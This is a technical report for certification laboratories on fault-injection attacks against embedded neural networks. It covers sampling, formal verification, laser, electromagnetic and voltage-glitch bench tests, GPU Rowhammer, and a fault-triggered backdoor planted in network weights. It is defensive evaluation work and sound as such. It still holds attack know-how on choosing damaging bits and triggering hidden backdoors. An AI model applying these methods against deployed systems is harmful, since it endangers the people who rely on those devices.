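Even a small network has more possible faults than most teams want to simulate, especially if they test each fault on thousands of inputs. Statistical fault injection tests a random sample and estimates the failure rate from it, much as a pollster estimates the result of an election. The standard formula for the sample size is

n = N / (1 + e² × (N - 1) / (t² × p × (1 - p)))

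Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, and t is a factor that depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%). The expected share of faults that cause a failure, p, is unknown in advance, so engineers normally use 0.5, which gives the largest sample.

The digit classifier that Dumont and colleagues attacked has 620 weights of 8 bits, or 4,960 weight bits. For a margin of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the calculation is

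n = 4,960 / (1 + 0.0025 × 4,959 / 0.9604) ≈ 357

If 36 of the 357 sampled flips change the network's answer, the estimated failure rate is about 10%, and the true rate very probably lies between 5% and 15%.

The required sample of faults hardly grows with the size of the network. Even with billions of possible faults, it never exceeds 385 for a five-point margin of error or 1,537 for a margin of 2.5 points. In *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (2024), Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe tested 1,550 flips in each set of parameters, such as the weights of one layer, of a network that originally had 31 million parameters. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025) uses the same cap of 1,550.

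TreeFI, the method of Bires and colleagues, gets by with far fewer injections. In 32-bit floating-point numbers, the damage from a flip depends heavily on the value it hits. The method sorts each layer's values into ranges in which a given flip causes a similar change, then divides the injections among the ranges in proportion to

W × √(r × (1 - r))

where W is how common the range is and r is a risk score between 0 and 1. Compared with an earlier statistical method, this reduced the number of injections by a factor of 45 on average for neuron outputs and 11 for weights, with the same target accuracy. For the small network ResNet8, Bires and colleagues also tested every possible fault in the neuron outputs on 5,000 inputs, so they could check the estimates against the true rates.

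The saving probably doesn't carry over to microcontrollers. Flipping a given bit of an 8-bit integer moves it by the same number of steps whatever its value, so the sorting would have very little variation to use. The formula also assigns few injections to ranges where r is close to 1, because a failure rate is easy to estimate when nearly every fault causes a failure. That is sensible for estimating a rate, but a security evaluator wants to examine those faults most closely.

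### What a random sample can't rule out

Suppose that exactly five of the 4,960 bits are dangerous. A sample of 357 leaves out any particular bit with a probability of 4,603/4,960, or 92.8%, so the chance that it leaves out all five is about

0.928⁵ ≈ 0.69

More than two times out of three, the laboratory would find no failures and report a rate of 0% with a margin of five points. The report would be correct, because the true rate is 0.1%, but useless as evidence of security against an attacker, who needs only one of the five dangerous bits. At 95% confidence, a sample of 357 without a failure shows only that there are no more than about 40 dangerous bits.

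To have a 95% chance of including at least one of the five, the laboratory would need to sample about 2,200 bits, nearly half of the total. Testing all 4,960 would be better and would take about eight minutes at a tenth of a second each. The laboratory would have reason to sample only when there are too many combinations to test, which is also when a sample is least likely to include the dangerous ones. The pedestrian detector has about 47 trillion possible combinations of three bit-sets. If a million of them were dangerous, a random sample of 1,537 would have roughly a one in 30,000 chance of containing any.

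*Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes an experiment in which this kind of average concealed a serious weakness. In each of 500 trials, the researchers randomly flipped about 0.03% of the weight bits in OPT-125M, a small language model. They measured the damage by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most trials, but in 26 it exceeded 100, the threshold for a catastrophic failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442. The researchers traced such failures to single bits that could cause catastrophic damage alone, so an attacker who knew one of those bits would need to flip only that bit.

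A random sample of faults is still useful in a security evaluation as a baseline for directed searches. If a search finds nothing worse than the random sample, the search is probably flawed.

### Proving that no single fault matters

Formal verification tries to prove that no fault of a certain type changes a network's answer, which testing a sample of faults can't show. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BFAVerifier, the first such method for quantised networks. It assumes an attacker who can flip up to four bits in any one parameter, whether a weight or a bias. BFAVerifier tries to prove that the network still gives the right answer for a particular picture and for every picture that differs only slightly from it.

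It first replaces the parameter with the range of values it could take. A single flip can turn an 8-bit weight of 5 into 1, 4, 7, 13, 21, 37, 69 or -123, so the tool works with the range from 1 to 69 and the separate value -123. It then calculates, layer by layer, how high and low each neuron's output could go. If the correct class still has the highest output in every case, the parameter is safe. One calculation covers many possible faults, which made the method up to 30 times faster than checking each fault separately.

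The calculated ranges are wider than the real ones, so the first stage sometimes fails to clear a harmless parameter. For the parameters that remain, BFAVerifier translates the exact question into a mixed-integer linear programme, a standard optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. A commercial solver then either completes the proof or finds a fault that breaks the network. This second stage can take a very long time.

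Zhang and colleagues tested fully connected networks that read handwritten digits. The tool settled all 2,160 questions about networks with up to about 52,000 parameters. For the largest network with complete results, which has about 130,000 parameters, it settled 306 of 360 questions within the one-hour limit. On a data-centre graphics processor, the first stage took about 12 minutes per question when the picture was fixed and 34 minutes when it could vary. For networks with up to six million parameters, the researchers checked only a random selection of the parameters.

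The results were worse for ACAS Xu, a safety-critical collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Researchers often use small networks trained for it to test verifiers. Zhang and colleagues took 55 combinations of a network and a safety property that held without faults, and checked each one against up to one, two and four bit flips in a single parameter. In the 165 resulting checks, BFAVerifier proved that the property still held in 14, found a damaging fault in 133 and ran out of time in 18. Yet its first stage alone had cleared at least 98% of the parameters on average for every property, so a random sample of faults would have made those networks look safe.

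For a certification laboratory, the proofs have several limits:

- They cover one faulty parameter at a time. The pedestrian detector has 16,384 weights but 134 million pairs of weights, and its acceptance criterion allows three faults.
- The verified network stores its weights as integers but calculates in floating point. A microcontroller that shifts and clamps integers may give slightly different results.
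- Weights and biases have the same width, 4 or 8 bits, so the proofs don't cover the more dangerous 32-bit biases that many devices use.
- The experiments don't include convolutional networks. Zhang and colleagues say the method extends to them but would lose precision.

For a single fixed picture, an evaluator can get the same certainty as formal verification by simulating every single-bit fault with the chip's own arithmetic. Formal verification is worth the effort when the claim has to hold for a range of inputs, since nobody can simulate every picture a camera might take.

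A theoretical result from September 2026 suggests that some extensions will be hard. An ordinary verifier treats a network's weights as constants, which keeps its equations linear. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that when many weights can vary within continuous ranges, the equations multiply one unknown by another, and the problem moves into a class that theorists generally believe is harder than the one existing verifiers are built for. Wurm proves this even for networks without an activation function, and shows that making the ranges very narrow doesn't make the problem easier.

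That is a problem for analogue AI chips, where every weight is slightly inaccurate. The implications for bit-flips are less clear. A flipped weight can take only a few values, so each faulty network has constant weights and an ordinary verifier can handle it. The obstacle is the number of such networks. Wurm also leaves open how hard the problem is when only one parameter varies.

### Faults that the tools leave out

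Tools that change only weights can't imitate a fault that disrupts the program. Gaine and colleagues used such a fault to make a chip repeat its previous answer, and these tools would have missed it because every weight was correct. According to the study of the Intel accelerator, simulation in general can't reproduce corrupted control flow or a pulse that hits whatever data happens to be moving through the chip. Some pulses made the accelerator hang until the researchers cut its power. LLTFI can inject faults into instructions, but only in the intermediate code, before the compiler has chosen the final machine instructions. An evaluator who wants to know what happens if an attacker skips a particular machine instruction needs to simulate the final compiled program.

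The framework-level tools can change intermediate values, but these get less attention than weights. The backdoor that Hommes and colleagues planted responds to faults in a feature map, the grid of numbers that one layer passes to the next, so a test that injects faults only into weights would never trigger it.

Framework-level tools also miss faults in the code a compiler generates, because they don't contain that code. Chen and colleagues searched 16 networks compiled with TVM and Glow, two widely used compilers, and found an average of 16,599 dangerous bits in each. In their Rowhammer attacks on real memory, 71% of the successful attacks needed only one bit flip. The compiled programs were for larger computers, so the numbers may be quite different on a microcontroller and would have to be measured there.

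Most tools also assume one fault at a time. Bires and colleagues put multi-bit faults outside their scope, and Tonetto and colleagues insert a single brief fault per run. Real disturbances often don't fit this assumption. Breier and colleagues, for example, used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt many weights at once. A laboratory can fairly easily program a given pattern of faults into a framework-level tool, but it is harder to find out which patterns the attacker's equipment produces, and the tool can't provide that information.

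An evaluator may be unable to simulate a commercial accelerator. ENFOR-SA works on Gemmini, a design that anyone can download, but Intel has not published the layout of its accelerator's chip or a way to read the chip's internal state. Researchers found no documented way to check which firmware the device was running, so an evaluator would struggle to define the target of evaluation. In smartcard certification, chipmakers give laboratories confidential design documents. Makers of AI accelerators could do the same, but a laboratory that buys the device in a shop has no leverage to obtain them.

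Most of the research is on image classification, as Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues note. Their own network labels every pixel of a road scene as road, vegetation, sky and so on, and they measure the share of pixels whose label changes. This is a reasonable general measure, but the harm also depends on which pixels change. A fault that relabels 2% of them could be trivial at the edge of the sky but fatal on a lane marking. Tools for other kinds of network are appearing, such as *GoldenTransformer* (2025) for transformers, the design behind language models. The evaluator still has to define what counts as a failure for a glucose predictor or a motor controller.

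Laboratories still lack a shared benchmark, which would help them more than any other missing piece. Tonetto and colleagues count changed answers, Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues count changed pixels, and Chen and colleagues count bits that reduce a network to guessing, all on different networks. No one can tell from these figures whether two laboratories would agree about the same device. The identical results from ENFOR-SA and HDFIT are encouraging, but they show only that two simulators treat one design alike. The laser tests by Dumont and colleagues are a good model for a comparison with hardware, though they involved very small networks. A benchmark could build on them with a few small networks, a named microcontroller and a list of faults whose effects have been measured on the chip. Each laboratory would run the list through its own tools before its first evaluation and publish any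 differences from the measured effects.

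## Testing the physical device

Simulation shows what a fault would do to a network, but a laboratory has to disturb a real device to find out whether anyone can cause that fault on the product's chip. The evaluation methodology of the Common Criteria (2022) treats a chip and the software running on it as a composite product. If resistance to physical attack depends on both, the methodology requires evaluators to test the finished product, not a simulator or an emulator. This applies to an embedded network because the chip determines which bits a fault can change, and the network determines which of those changes do harm.

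A bench test can correct a simulation by showing that the equipment cannot cause the faults that looked most dangerous, or that it causes others nobody had thought to simulate.

### The order of work

A laboratory starts by characterising the chip without the network. It runs a short program with a known result, disturbs the chip at many places and moments, and records what changes. In 2021, Dumont and colleagues had a microcontroller read a word of 32 zeros and then a word of 32 ones while they fired a laser at its Flash memory. The laser changed zeros to ones but never ones to zeros, so their fault model for that chip included only bit-sets. Gaine and colleagues used a series of subtractions to look for skipped instructions. If the final value was too high, the processor had skipped a subtraction.

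A laboratory can easily overlook a weakness at this stage. Gaine and colleagues could cause skips with an electromagnetic probe over only about one eight-hundredth of the chip's surface. A laboratory that scanned the chip in large steps could miss such an area and conclude that the chip resists electromagnetic pulses. In the 2021 laser scan, a few points seemed insensitive only because leftover packaging plastic blocked the beam.

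Next, the laboratory checks the fault model by repeating each type of fault on different stored values and counting how often it succeeds. If the chip behaves differently from the simulation, for example because a pulse always changes two neighbouring bits, the laboratory has to correct the simulation and run the search again. It loads the real network and tries the faults that the search selected only after completing this check and any corrections.

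The last step is to compare the device's measured results with the simulation's predictions, preferably picture by picture. The device and the simulation can both score 39% by coincidence while failing on different pictures. If both process the same pictures with the same faults, they should give the same answers, and the laboratory should try to explain any that differ.

### Changing weights with a laser

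In 2019, Hou, Breier and colleagues used a laser to disturb activation functions on an embedded device (*Experimental Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Resistance Against Fault Injection Attacks*). In 2023, Dumont and colleagues were the first to attack a network's weights with a laser on a 32-bit microcontroller with Flash memory, and to choose the faults by simulation. They took the position of an evaluator, and their experiment is still the best published model for a certification test.

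The researchers began with a single neuron with four 8-bit weights. They could set each of the 32 bits in turn by moving the laser, and repeated trials gave the same result. They then loaded a tiny network that identifies three species of iris from four measurements of the flower. Setting five bits reduced its accuracy from 96% to about 30%, roughly what guessing would achieve.

The main test used the handwritten-digit classifier, which had 620 weights and 92% accuracy. Dumont and colleagues first attacked it without a search. They held the laser at one position, fired whenever the processor loaded a weight, measured the accuracy and moved to the next position. At the most damaging position, 25 bit-sets lowered accuracy by 65.5 percentage points. At some other positions, accuracy rose slightly.

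For the second round, they used the Bit-Set Constrained Attack, their search for the worst faults that this laser can cause, with a budget of 20 bit-sets. The laser now fired only when the processor loaded one of the selected weights. Accuracy fell to 39% after five faults and about 25% after ten, and the other ten faults did not lower it further. Ten selected faults therefore reduced accuracy about as much as 25 unselected ones.

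The most useful result for a laboratory is that the measurements closely matched the simulation, which suggests that evaluators can do most of their work in simulation and check a small selection on the bench. The measured damage was slightly greater than the simulated damage, and Dumont and colleagues suspect that the laser spot also affected neighbouring memory cells. If so, the network had more faults than were counted against the budget. In a certification test, the laboratory should therefore count the bits that changed rather than the laser pulses.

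Four limits affect how far the result carries over to a product:

- **The model was very small.** The invented pedestrian detector has 26 times as many weights. Dumont and colleagues argue that the complexity of the microcontroller is the real obstacle, since the evaluator has to work out how its Flash memory arranges the weights. Some faster microcontrollers also keep recently read data in a cache, so the processor may not read the Flash each time the program loads a weight.
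- **The chip was old.** Its manufacturing process, known as 90 nanometres, produces much larger structures than recent ones. Liu and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which a laser could still fault individual bits at 45 nanometres, though with some limitations.
- **The package was open.** Dumont and colleagues milled it away to expose the silicon. An attacker would have to do the same without destroying the chip or setting off a tamper sensor.
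- **The code contained a synchronisation signal.** It told the laser when the processor was about to load a weight, which a product's code would not do.

An evaluator can justify the added signal because it separates the effect of a fault from the difficulty of timing it. The timing difficulty then counts towards the attacker's effort score. An attacker might also manage without the signal. Gaine and colleagues point out that the many loops in a network's code produce a recognisable pattern in the chip's electromagnetic emissions, which could trigger the laser instead. But the program with the added signal is not the program in the target of evaluation, and its cryptographic hash will differ, so the laboratory should repeat at least a few of the most damaging faults on the unmodified program.

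The core of a protocol, based on the experiment, is to test the stored weights with faults that a search has selected for the specific chip, up to a fixed limit. The same kind of fault can also help an attacker recover the weights, so that risk needs a separate test.

### Skipping instructions

Gaine and colleagues, also in 2023, made the processor skip one instruction rather than changing the weights. Their network had about 71,000 parameters, sorted pictures of clothes into ten types and ran on a newer 32-bit microcontroller. It was 91% accurate on the full test set before they put it on the chip, but only 77% accurate on the 100 pictures used in the experiment. The inference library let some calculations overflow, and they had deliberately chosen the set of 100 with the lowest accuracy. A laboratory must therefore measure accuracy on the device itself without injecting faults, or it could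 blame an attack for an ordinary software error.

In one test, researchers disturbed the instruction that stores a neuron's bias, so that the neuron used a wrong value. The table shows the network's accuracy when they did this to each of four neurons.

| Neuron | Simulation | Laser | Electromagnetic pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Second | 26% | 26% | 37% |
| Third | 40% | 41% | 56% |
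| Fourth | 28% | 28% | 35% |

The laser results are within one percentage point of the simulation, but the electromagnetic pulses did up to 16 points less damage. An evaluator might conclude from this table alone that a simulated skip is a safe worst case for electromagnetic faults.

Gaine and colleagues rightly conclude from their test of the activation function that physical tests are necessary when a disturbance has complex effects. When the processor skipped the step that replaces negative values with zero, accuracy fell only to 74%, both in simulation and with a laser. With electromagnetic pulses it fell to 61%. Some pulses had apparently also set positive values to zero, which the simulation didn't include.

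They also made the processor leave the first layer's loop early, the fault that could make the chip repeat its previous answer. The layer has 32 filters, and skipping almost half of them made little difference. The electromagnetic results followed the simulated curve closely except at two points, where the board crashed and the accuracy appeared to fall sharply. For a safety evaluation, it would be better to count crashes separately.

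The laboratory should also record which wrong answers the network gives, because accuracy alone would not reveal them. A fault in the first neuron's bias made the network label about half of the pictures "T-shirt".

A protocol has to cover each stage of the program, including its loops, the loading of biases and the activation functions. It also has to check what remains in memory from one inference to the next.

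### Comparing number formats under one pulse

A manufacturer can often choose how many bits to use for each weight, and Breier and colleagues tested whether that choice affects resistance to electromagnetic pulses. They compared 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit and 4-bit integers, using the separate SRAM chip described earlier. They produced a total of 352 damaged copies of four networks, each copy with one corrupted piece of up to 4 megabytes, and ran them on 4,096 photographs from 1,000 classes.

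The table shows the accuracy of some of the networks after a pulse hit the piece containing the first, middle or last layers. Random guessing would give 0.1%.

| Network and format | No fault | First layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 32-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11, 16-bit floating point | 68.3% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.8% |
| VGG-11, 8-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |
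| VGG-11, 4-bit integer | 68.2% | 0.07% | 65.0% | 20.2% |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit integer | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50, 4-bit integer | 74.7% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.2% |

Breier and colleagues conclude that 8-bit integers offer the best balance between accuracy and resistance. The floating-point networks almost always collapsed. The one clear exception was the last piece of the 16-bit VGG-11, which was only 1.4 megabytes. The 8-bit integer networks held up better than the 4-bit ones. However, no format survived a pulse in the first layers, so an attacker will aim there.

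The advantage of integers may also depend on the chip. The pulses often turned whole bytes into 11111111 or 11111110. As signed 8-bit integers, these bytes are -1 and -2, which are so close to zero that the fault almost deleted the weight. In a floating-point number, the same bytes can produce an extremely large value or no valid number. On a chip where pulses left 10000000 instead, every affected 8-bit weight would become -128, and integers might perform much worse. A laboratory can check this with little effort by recording the pattern of wrong bytes on the product's own chip and applying it to each format in simulation. The pattern that Breier and colleagues recorded stayed the same for several days and after the chip was switched off and on, so a laboratory should be able to reuse such a recording.

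The study used a simple memory chip without error correction to isolate the effect of the number format. Because the damaged networks ran on a separate computer, the study covers damage to stored weights but not the behaviour of a complete device. An evaluation protocol based on it would also include faults that corrupt many bytes at once, tested separately in each part of the network and in each number format that the provider ships.

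### Triggering a planted backdoor

The networks in these experiments had no backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour planted through the supply chain, so the fault alone caused the harm. The attack that Hommes and colleagues published in July 2026 instead uses a single fault to trigger a backdoor.

In one study, researchers first measured which changes a fault could reliably cause on a 32-bit microcontroller. For example, a pulse during the calculations of a neural network's second layer changed one byte of that layer's output to 127, the highest possible value. They then trained a network to give a chosen answer whenever that byte was 127. In another version, they edited the weights of an already trained network directly, without training data.

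On the device, electromagnetic pulses caused the intended fault in 5.8% to 34.3% of attempts, and voltage glitches caused it in 32.2% to 100%. Whenever the fault occurred, the backdoored network gave the planted answer. The same single faults did not change the accuracy of a network without a backdoor.

A laboratory that tested its own freshly trained copy of the network would therefore find nothing wrong. It has to test the exact weights in the product, even if the provider offers a "representative" model. Existing methods for detecting backdoors may not help, because most look for a trigger in the input. Hommes and colleagues tried four detection methods, and none detected the backdoor in the second layer of a network for small colour pictures.

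An evaluator could look for this kind of backdoor in simulation. After measuring what values a fault produces on the chip, the evaluator would substitute them for the network's intermediate values, one at a time, and check whether many different pictures then get the same answer. If the network has 10,000 intermediate values and each faulted run takes a tenth of a second, as assumed for the pedestrian detector, testing one substitute value in every position takes about 17 minutes. This test would miss a backdoor that needs two coordinated faults, which Hommes and colleagues did not study either.

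Their success rates also show why a report needs to state the number of attempts. At 5.8%, an attacker needs about 17 attempts on average, and a laboratory that stopped after 20 would see no success about 30% of the time. In one of the electromagnetic tests, where 13% of attempts succeeded, the first success came after a median of six attempts. Such odds will hardly deter an attacker who can keep trying, provided that the failed attempts don't raise an alarm.

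### Laser, electromagnetic pulse or voltage glitch

*How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) describes the laser as the de facto standard in laboratories that certify security-critical chips. Breier and Hou estimate that a working laser bench costs around $100,000 and an electromagnetic one around $30,000. Gaine and colleagues give almost the same figures in euros.

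Attackers can spend far less than laboratories do. Breier and Hou mention a $30 circuit board that others used to glitch the voltage on Intel and AMD processors, and Colin O'Flynn published an electromagnetic tool that costs less than $50 to build. Laboratories pay mainly for precise positioning, repeatability and time saved, so the price of their equipment is a poor estimate of what an attack would cost.

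| | Voltage glitch | Electromagnetic pulse | Laser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Whole chip | One region of the chip | Down to a single bit |
| Equipment cost | About $30 to $600 | Under $50 for a home-built tool, about $30,000 for a full bench | About $500 for a crude set-up, about $100,000 for a full bench |
| Invasiveness | Connection to the power supply | Usually works through the closed package | Opened package, sometimes thinned silicon |
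| Repeatability | 32% to 100% (Hommes and colleagues) | 6% to 34% (Hommes and colleagues) | Same result in every repeat on one neuron (Dumont and colleagues, 2023) |

The last row can't be used to rank the methods, because success depends heavily on the chip, the fault the attacker wants and how long somebody has spent tuning the equipment. Hommes and colleagues used one board for the pulses and another, designed for fault experiments, for the glitches. Liu and colleagues list a success rate of nearly 100% for lasers and 1.4% for clock and voltage glitches, with each figure taken from a single experiment. Hommes and colleagues achieved a far higher rate with glitches.

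Laser testing gives the most control and is a sound choice for faults in individual stored bits, but it isn't enough on its own. It would probably have missed the extra damage that electromagnetic pulses did to the activation function, and it doesn't reproduce the corruption of thousands of bytes at once. It also requires opening the package, so it can't show whether the closed package would have kept an attacker out.

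A laboratory that uses only voltage glitches may quickly find glitches that make the chip skip instructions, but it can't choose which weight bit to change, so it leaves the worst combinations of weight faults untested. If a laboratory uses only electromagnetic pulses, a negative result is hard to interpret, because the chip may be resistant or the probe may be too coarse or in the wrong place.

O'Flynn found that voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses cause similar voltage disturbances inside a chip. These disturbances can occur in different parts of the circuit, however, so a sensor that watches the supply voltage in one corner may not detect a pulse in another. In *Security through Transparency*, Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) broke the secure boot of the RP2350, a microcontroller with special protection against fault injection. Secure boot checks that a device runs only approved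 software. Their five attacks drew on voltage, electromagnetic and laser faults. No neural network was involved, but a provider who wants to rely on one type of test should have to explain why the others don't matter.

The laboratory should choose its test methods to match the claim. For the pedestrian detector, it would use a laser to set bits in Flash memory. These changes last, so it would reload the weights after each trial. The separate claim about instruction skips assumes a small device hidden on the power supply, so voltage glitches are the natural test. If the claim also covered someone holding a probe against the closed controller, the laboratory would have to add electromagnetic pulses.

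Published experiments are of limited help in predicting which attacks will work on a new chip. Hommes and colleagues list 17 earlier physical experiments on embedded networks. Only five used 32-bit microcontrollers, all with Cortex-M3 or Cortex-M4 processors, and another five used simple 8-bit microcontrollers. A laboratory that receives a more powerful chip has to characterise it from the beginning, and the provider should expect to pay for that work.

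### What a test report must contain

The Common Criteria methodology requires evaluators to describe a test in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it and get an equivalent result. They must record how they set up the equipment, the starting conditions, how they caused and observed the behaviour, the expected and actual results, and how they ended the test. They must also make sure their measuring instruments are calibrated.

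For a fault-injection test on an embedded network, the report would need:

- the hash of the program and weights tested, the chip's revision, the number of chips, and every difference from the product, such as an added signal, a slower clock or a missing component
- how the laboratory opened the package, which areas it couldn't reach, and whether the device still worked normally afterwards
- the equipment, its calibration and its exact settings
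- the areas and periods scanned, how finely the laboratory scanned them, and which types of fault it did and didn't observe
- the faults selected in simulation, the search that selected them, and the predicted answer for each picture
- every attempt, with successful faults, misses, crashes and unexpected effects counted separately
- the accuracy on the same device without faults, before and after the test
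- any difference between prediction and measurement that the laboratory couldn't explain
- the time spent, and the rule for when to stop

Differences between the tested device and the product deserve more attention than they usually get. Gaine and colleagues halved the chip's clock speed for their laser tests, and Hommes and colleagues added code that sent out the second layer's results, then removed it before the later tests. Both changes are reasonable in research, but in a certification report the laboratory would have to show that such a change didn't make the device easier or harder to attack. Measuring the accuracy again after the test matters because a laser can leave lasting faults, which could affect every later trial.

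The exact settings would help an attacker as much as they would help a second laboratory, so they belong in a confidential annex for the certification body. The public report should include only the fault model and the results.

Under the methodology, a repeated test should give an identical overall result, which is realistic for a password check but not for the success rate of a physical fault. Suppose the first laboratory causes the intended fault in 100 of 800 attempts, or 12.5%. The statistical margin is only about two percentage points, yet a second laboratory might get 8% because its probe sits slightly differently. Hommes and colleagues found higher rates at some working positions than at others. The two laboratories should therefore agree beforehand on what counts as the same result. A sensible rule would require the second laboratory to cause the same type of fault and see the same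 wrong answers within the fault budget, even if it needs more attempts.

If none of 300 attempts succeeds, the true success rate is probably below 1%, but only for the position, settings and chip tested. A second laboratory can check this negative result only if the first has reported where it attacked the chip and for how long.

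## Testing for memory faults caused by software

The invented pedestrian detector needed no Rowhammer test because its microcontroller has only Flash and SRAM. If the carmaker moved the same network to a larger computer that also runs the navigation and the passengers' apps, the weights would be stored in DRAM, in the same chips as the apps' data. A malicious app might then change a weight without anyone touching the car. A laser bench can't reproduce this attack, so the laboratory would need a separate claim for it, with its own fault model and fault budget. An attack through an app would also no longer rate as "very low" feasibility under the access-based method in ISO/SAE 21434.

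### How repeated access flips a bit

The charge in a DRAM cell slowly leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row at a fixed interval, typically 64 milliseconds in the DDR3 and DDR4 memory of ordinary computers. Each time a program opens a row, it makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak slightly faster. If the program opens the row often enough between two refreshes, the weakest cells nearby lose their bits, and the next refresh restores the wrong value. On the graphics cards tested in *GPUThor*, the first bit flips appeared after 12,300 to 15,800 openings.

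Since DDR4, memory chips have included a countermeasure called target row refresh, which detects rows that a program opens unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a few rows at a time, and researchers have repeatedly found access patterns that it misses. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) cites one method that flipped bits in 99.9% of the rows of DDR4 chips with this protection.

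To choose what damage to cause, an attacker needs a vulnerable memory chip and a program running on the device. They also have to know the weights, map the vulnerable cells of that particular chip, and get the operating system to place the weights on suitable cells. An evaluator can check some of these conditions without testing the device. For example, if a device runs only signed software from one supplier, an attacker has to break into that software first. Even then, the evaluator shouldn't dismiss the attack too quickly, because *Don't Knock!* also cites two teams who flipped bits remotely just by sending network packets.

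### From a desktop computer to graphics cards

*Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) studied Rowhammer flips in networks with floating-point weights, and found that the program usually kept running with the damaged values instead of crashing. A year later, Yao and colleagues gave the first full demonstration on quantised networks in *DeepHammer*, from the search for damaging bits to the flips in real memory. They attacked twelve combinations of network and data set on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory, and reduced the accuracy of every one to roughly the level of guessing with between 2 and 24 flips. Mapping the memory took about five hours for each of its 16 banks, the separate blocks of a memory module. After that, each attack took less than ten minutes.

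Their memory module was very vulnerable, with about 600,000 flippable bits, and ResNet-20 collapsed after 21 flips. To imitate better memory, they repeated the attack using only a random share of those bits. With 0.1% of them, two of the four networks still collapsed, but ResNet-20 did not. Its 270,000 weights fill only about 66 pages (the 4-kilobyte blocks in which an operating system allocates memory), so there were few ways to match a damaging weight bit to a flippable cell. Small embedded networks should have the same advantage, but only where flippable cells are rare.

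Restarting the computer could reverse the direction in which a position flipped, because the memory system scrambles the data it stores, but the vulnerable positions stayed the same. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a weight bit just because its memory cell flipped in a direction that wouldn't help an attacker during the test.

In 2025 researchers at the University of Toronto extended Rowhammer to graphics cards with an attack called GPUHammer. TechRadar's *Nvidia warns users some GPUs could be at risk of damaging cyberattack* reports that a single bit flip cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 1%. But the researchers found only about 16 flippable bits per gigabyte on Nvidia's RTX A6000 card, and Nvidia advised customers to switch on error correction. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) reports that two other teams used bit flips in a graphics card's memory in 2026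 to take control of the whole computer. Their attacks worked only when the IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was switched off. An attacker with that much control can overwrite all the weights, so they don't need to find a single bit that would ruin the model.

The Toronto team published its stronger attack, *GPUThor*, in August 2026. It concentrates more of the accesses on the rows next to the target while still escaping the chip's countermeasure. The researchers ran the old and new patterns on four banks of each of four cards, with error correction off:

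| Card | Flippable bits, 2025 pattern | Flippable bits, 2026 pattern | Per gigabyte, 2026 pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 378,000 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 73,000 |

A laboratory that tested an A6000 with the best method of 2025 would have found 22 flippable bits in a card that had more than 57,000. It would also have ranked the card equal to the A4500, which has far fewer. The number of row openings before the first flip is no better a guide to how many bits can flip. The A5000 had by far the most flippable bits, yet it needed more openings than any of the other cards.

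### What is left of the advice to use error correction

The A6000's error-correcting code appears to be the common type that repairs one wrong bit and detects two in each block, which holds 16 bytes of data. Three wrong bits in a block can make the code change a fourth and report a successful repair. The researchers had to infer the code's design from the card's behaviour because Nvidia doesn't publish it.

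Two flips in one block hardly ever happened when flips were rare, but they did at the new rates. With error correction on, four banks of the A6000 produced 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, about one per hour of hammering, and one triple error that it handled incorrectly without reporting it. The researchers used both kinds of error to take control of the computer. Contrary to the report in The Next Web, they showed this only on the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let them switch error correction on.

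Even a detected error can be serious in a safety-critical device, because it stops all work on the card until somebody resets it. An attacker can therefore switch off a network that has error correction whenever they like. Programs also kept running for about 10 milliseconds after a detected error and could still read the corrupted data. That may be enough time for a small network to finish an inference with a wrong weight. An evaluator should test whether the rest of the system discards the result of that inference, and what the system does while the card restarts.

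Nvidia has changed its advice. Its August notice recommends monitoring memory errors and using error correction together with the IOMMU, according to a security bulletin from OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres. OSG adds that error correction alone isn't complete protection and that a driver update won't fully fix the problem. Monitoring is useful because an attack usually causes many corrected errors before a serious one. However, the researchers found that the card's counter of corrected errors largely stops counting after a few thousand.

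The four cards are workstation parts that cloud providers also rent out. A hospital computer that analyses scans could well contain one, but neither the paper nor OSG's summary of the notice mentions their use in cars, aircraft or medical devices. Nvidia's Jetson modules, small computers for robots and drones, are much more likely to end up in such products. Nvidia's 2025 advice to switch on error correction included Jetson, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, but this was a precaution and doesn't show that anyone had flipped bits in a Jetson. These modules use LPDDR, a low-power DRAM, whereas the four cards use GDDR6. The new attack caused no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards that the researchers tried, or on cards with other kinds of graphics memory. Other researchers have flipped bits in LPDDR, though, so a Jetson-based product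 needs its own measurements.

### Different chips, different vulnerable bits

Which cells are weak depends on tiny variations in manufacturing. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules, each from a different maker. They found at least one flippable bit in 7.1% of the pages in the SK Hynix module, 36.7% in the Micron module and 60.9% in the Samsung module. With one module per maker, they couldn't measure how much modules of the same type differ, but they cite earlier work in which the differences were large enough to identify individual chips.

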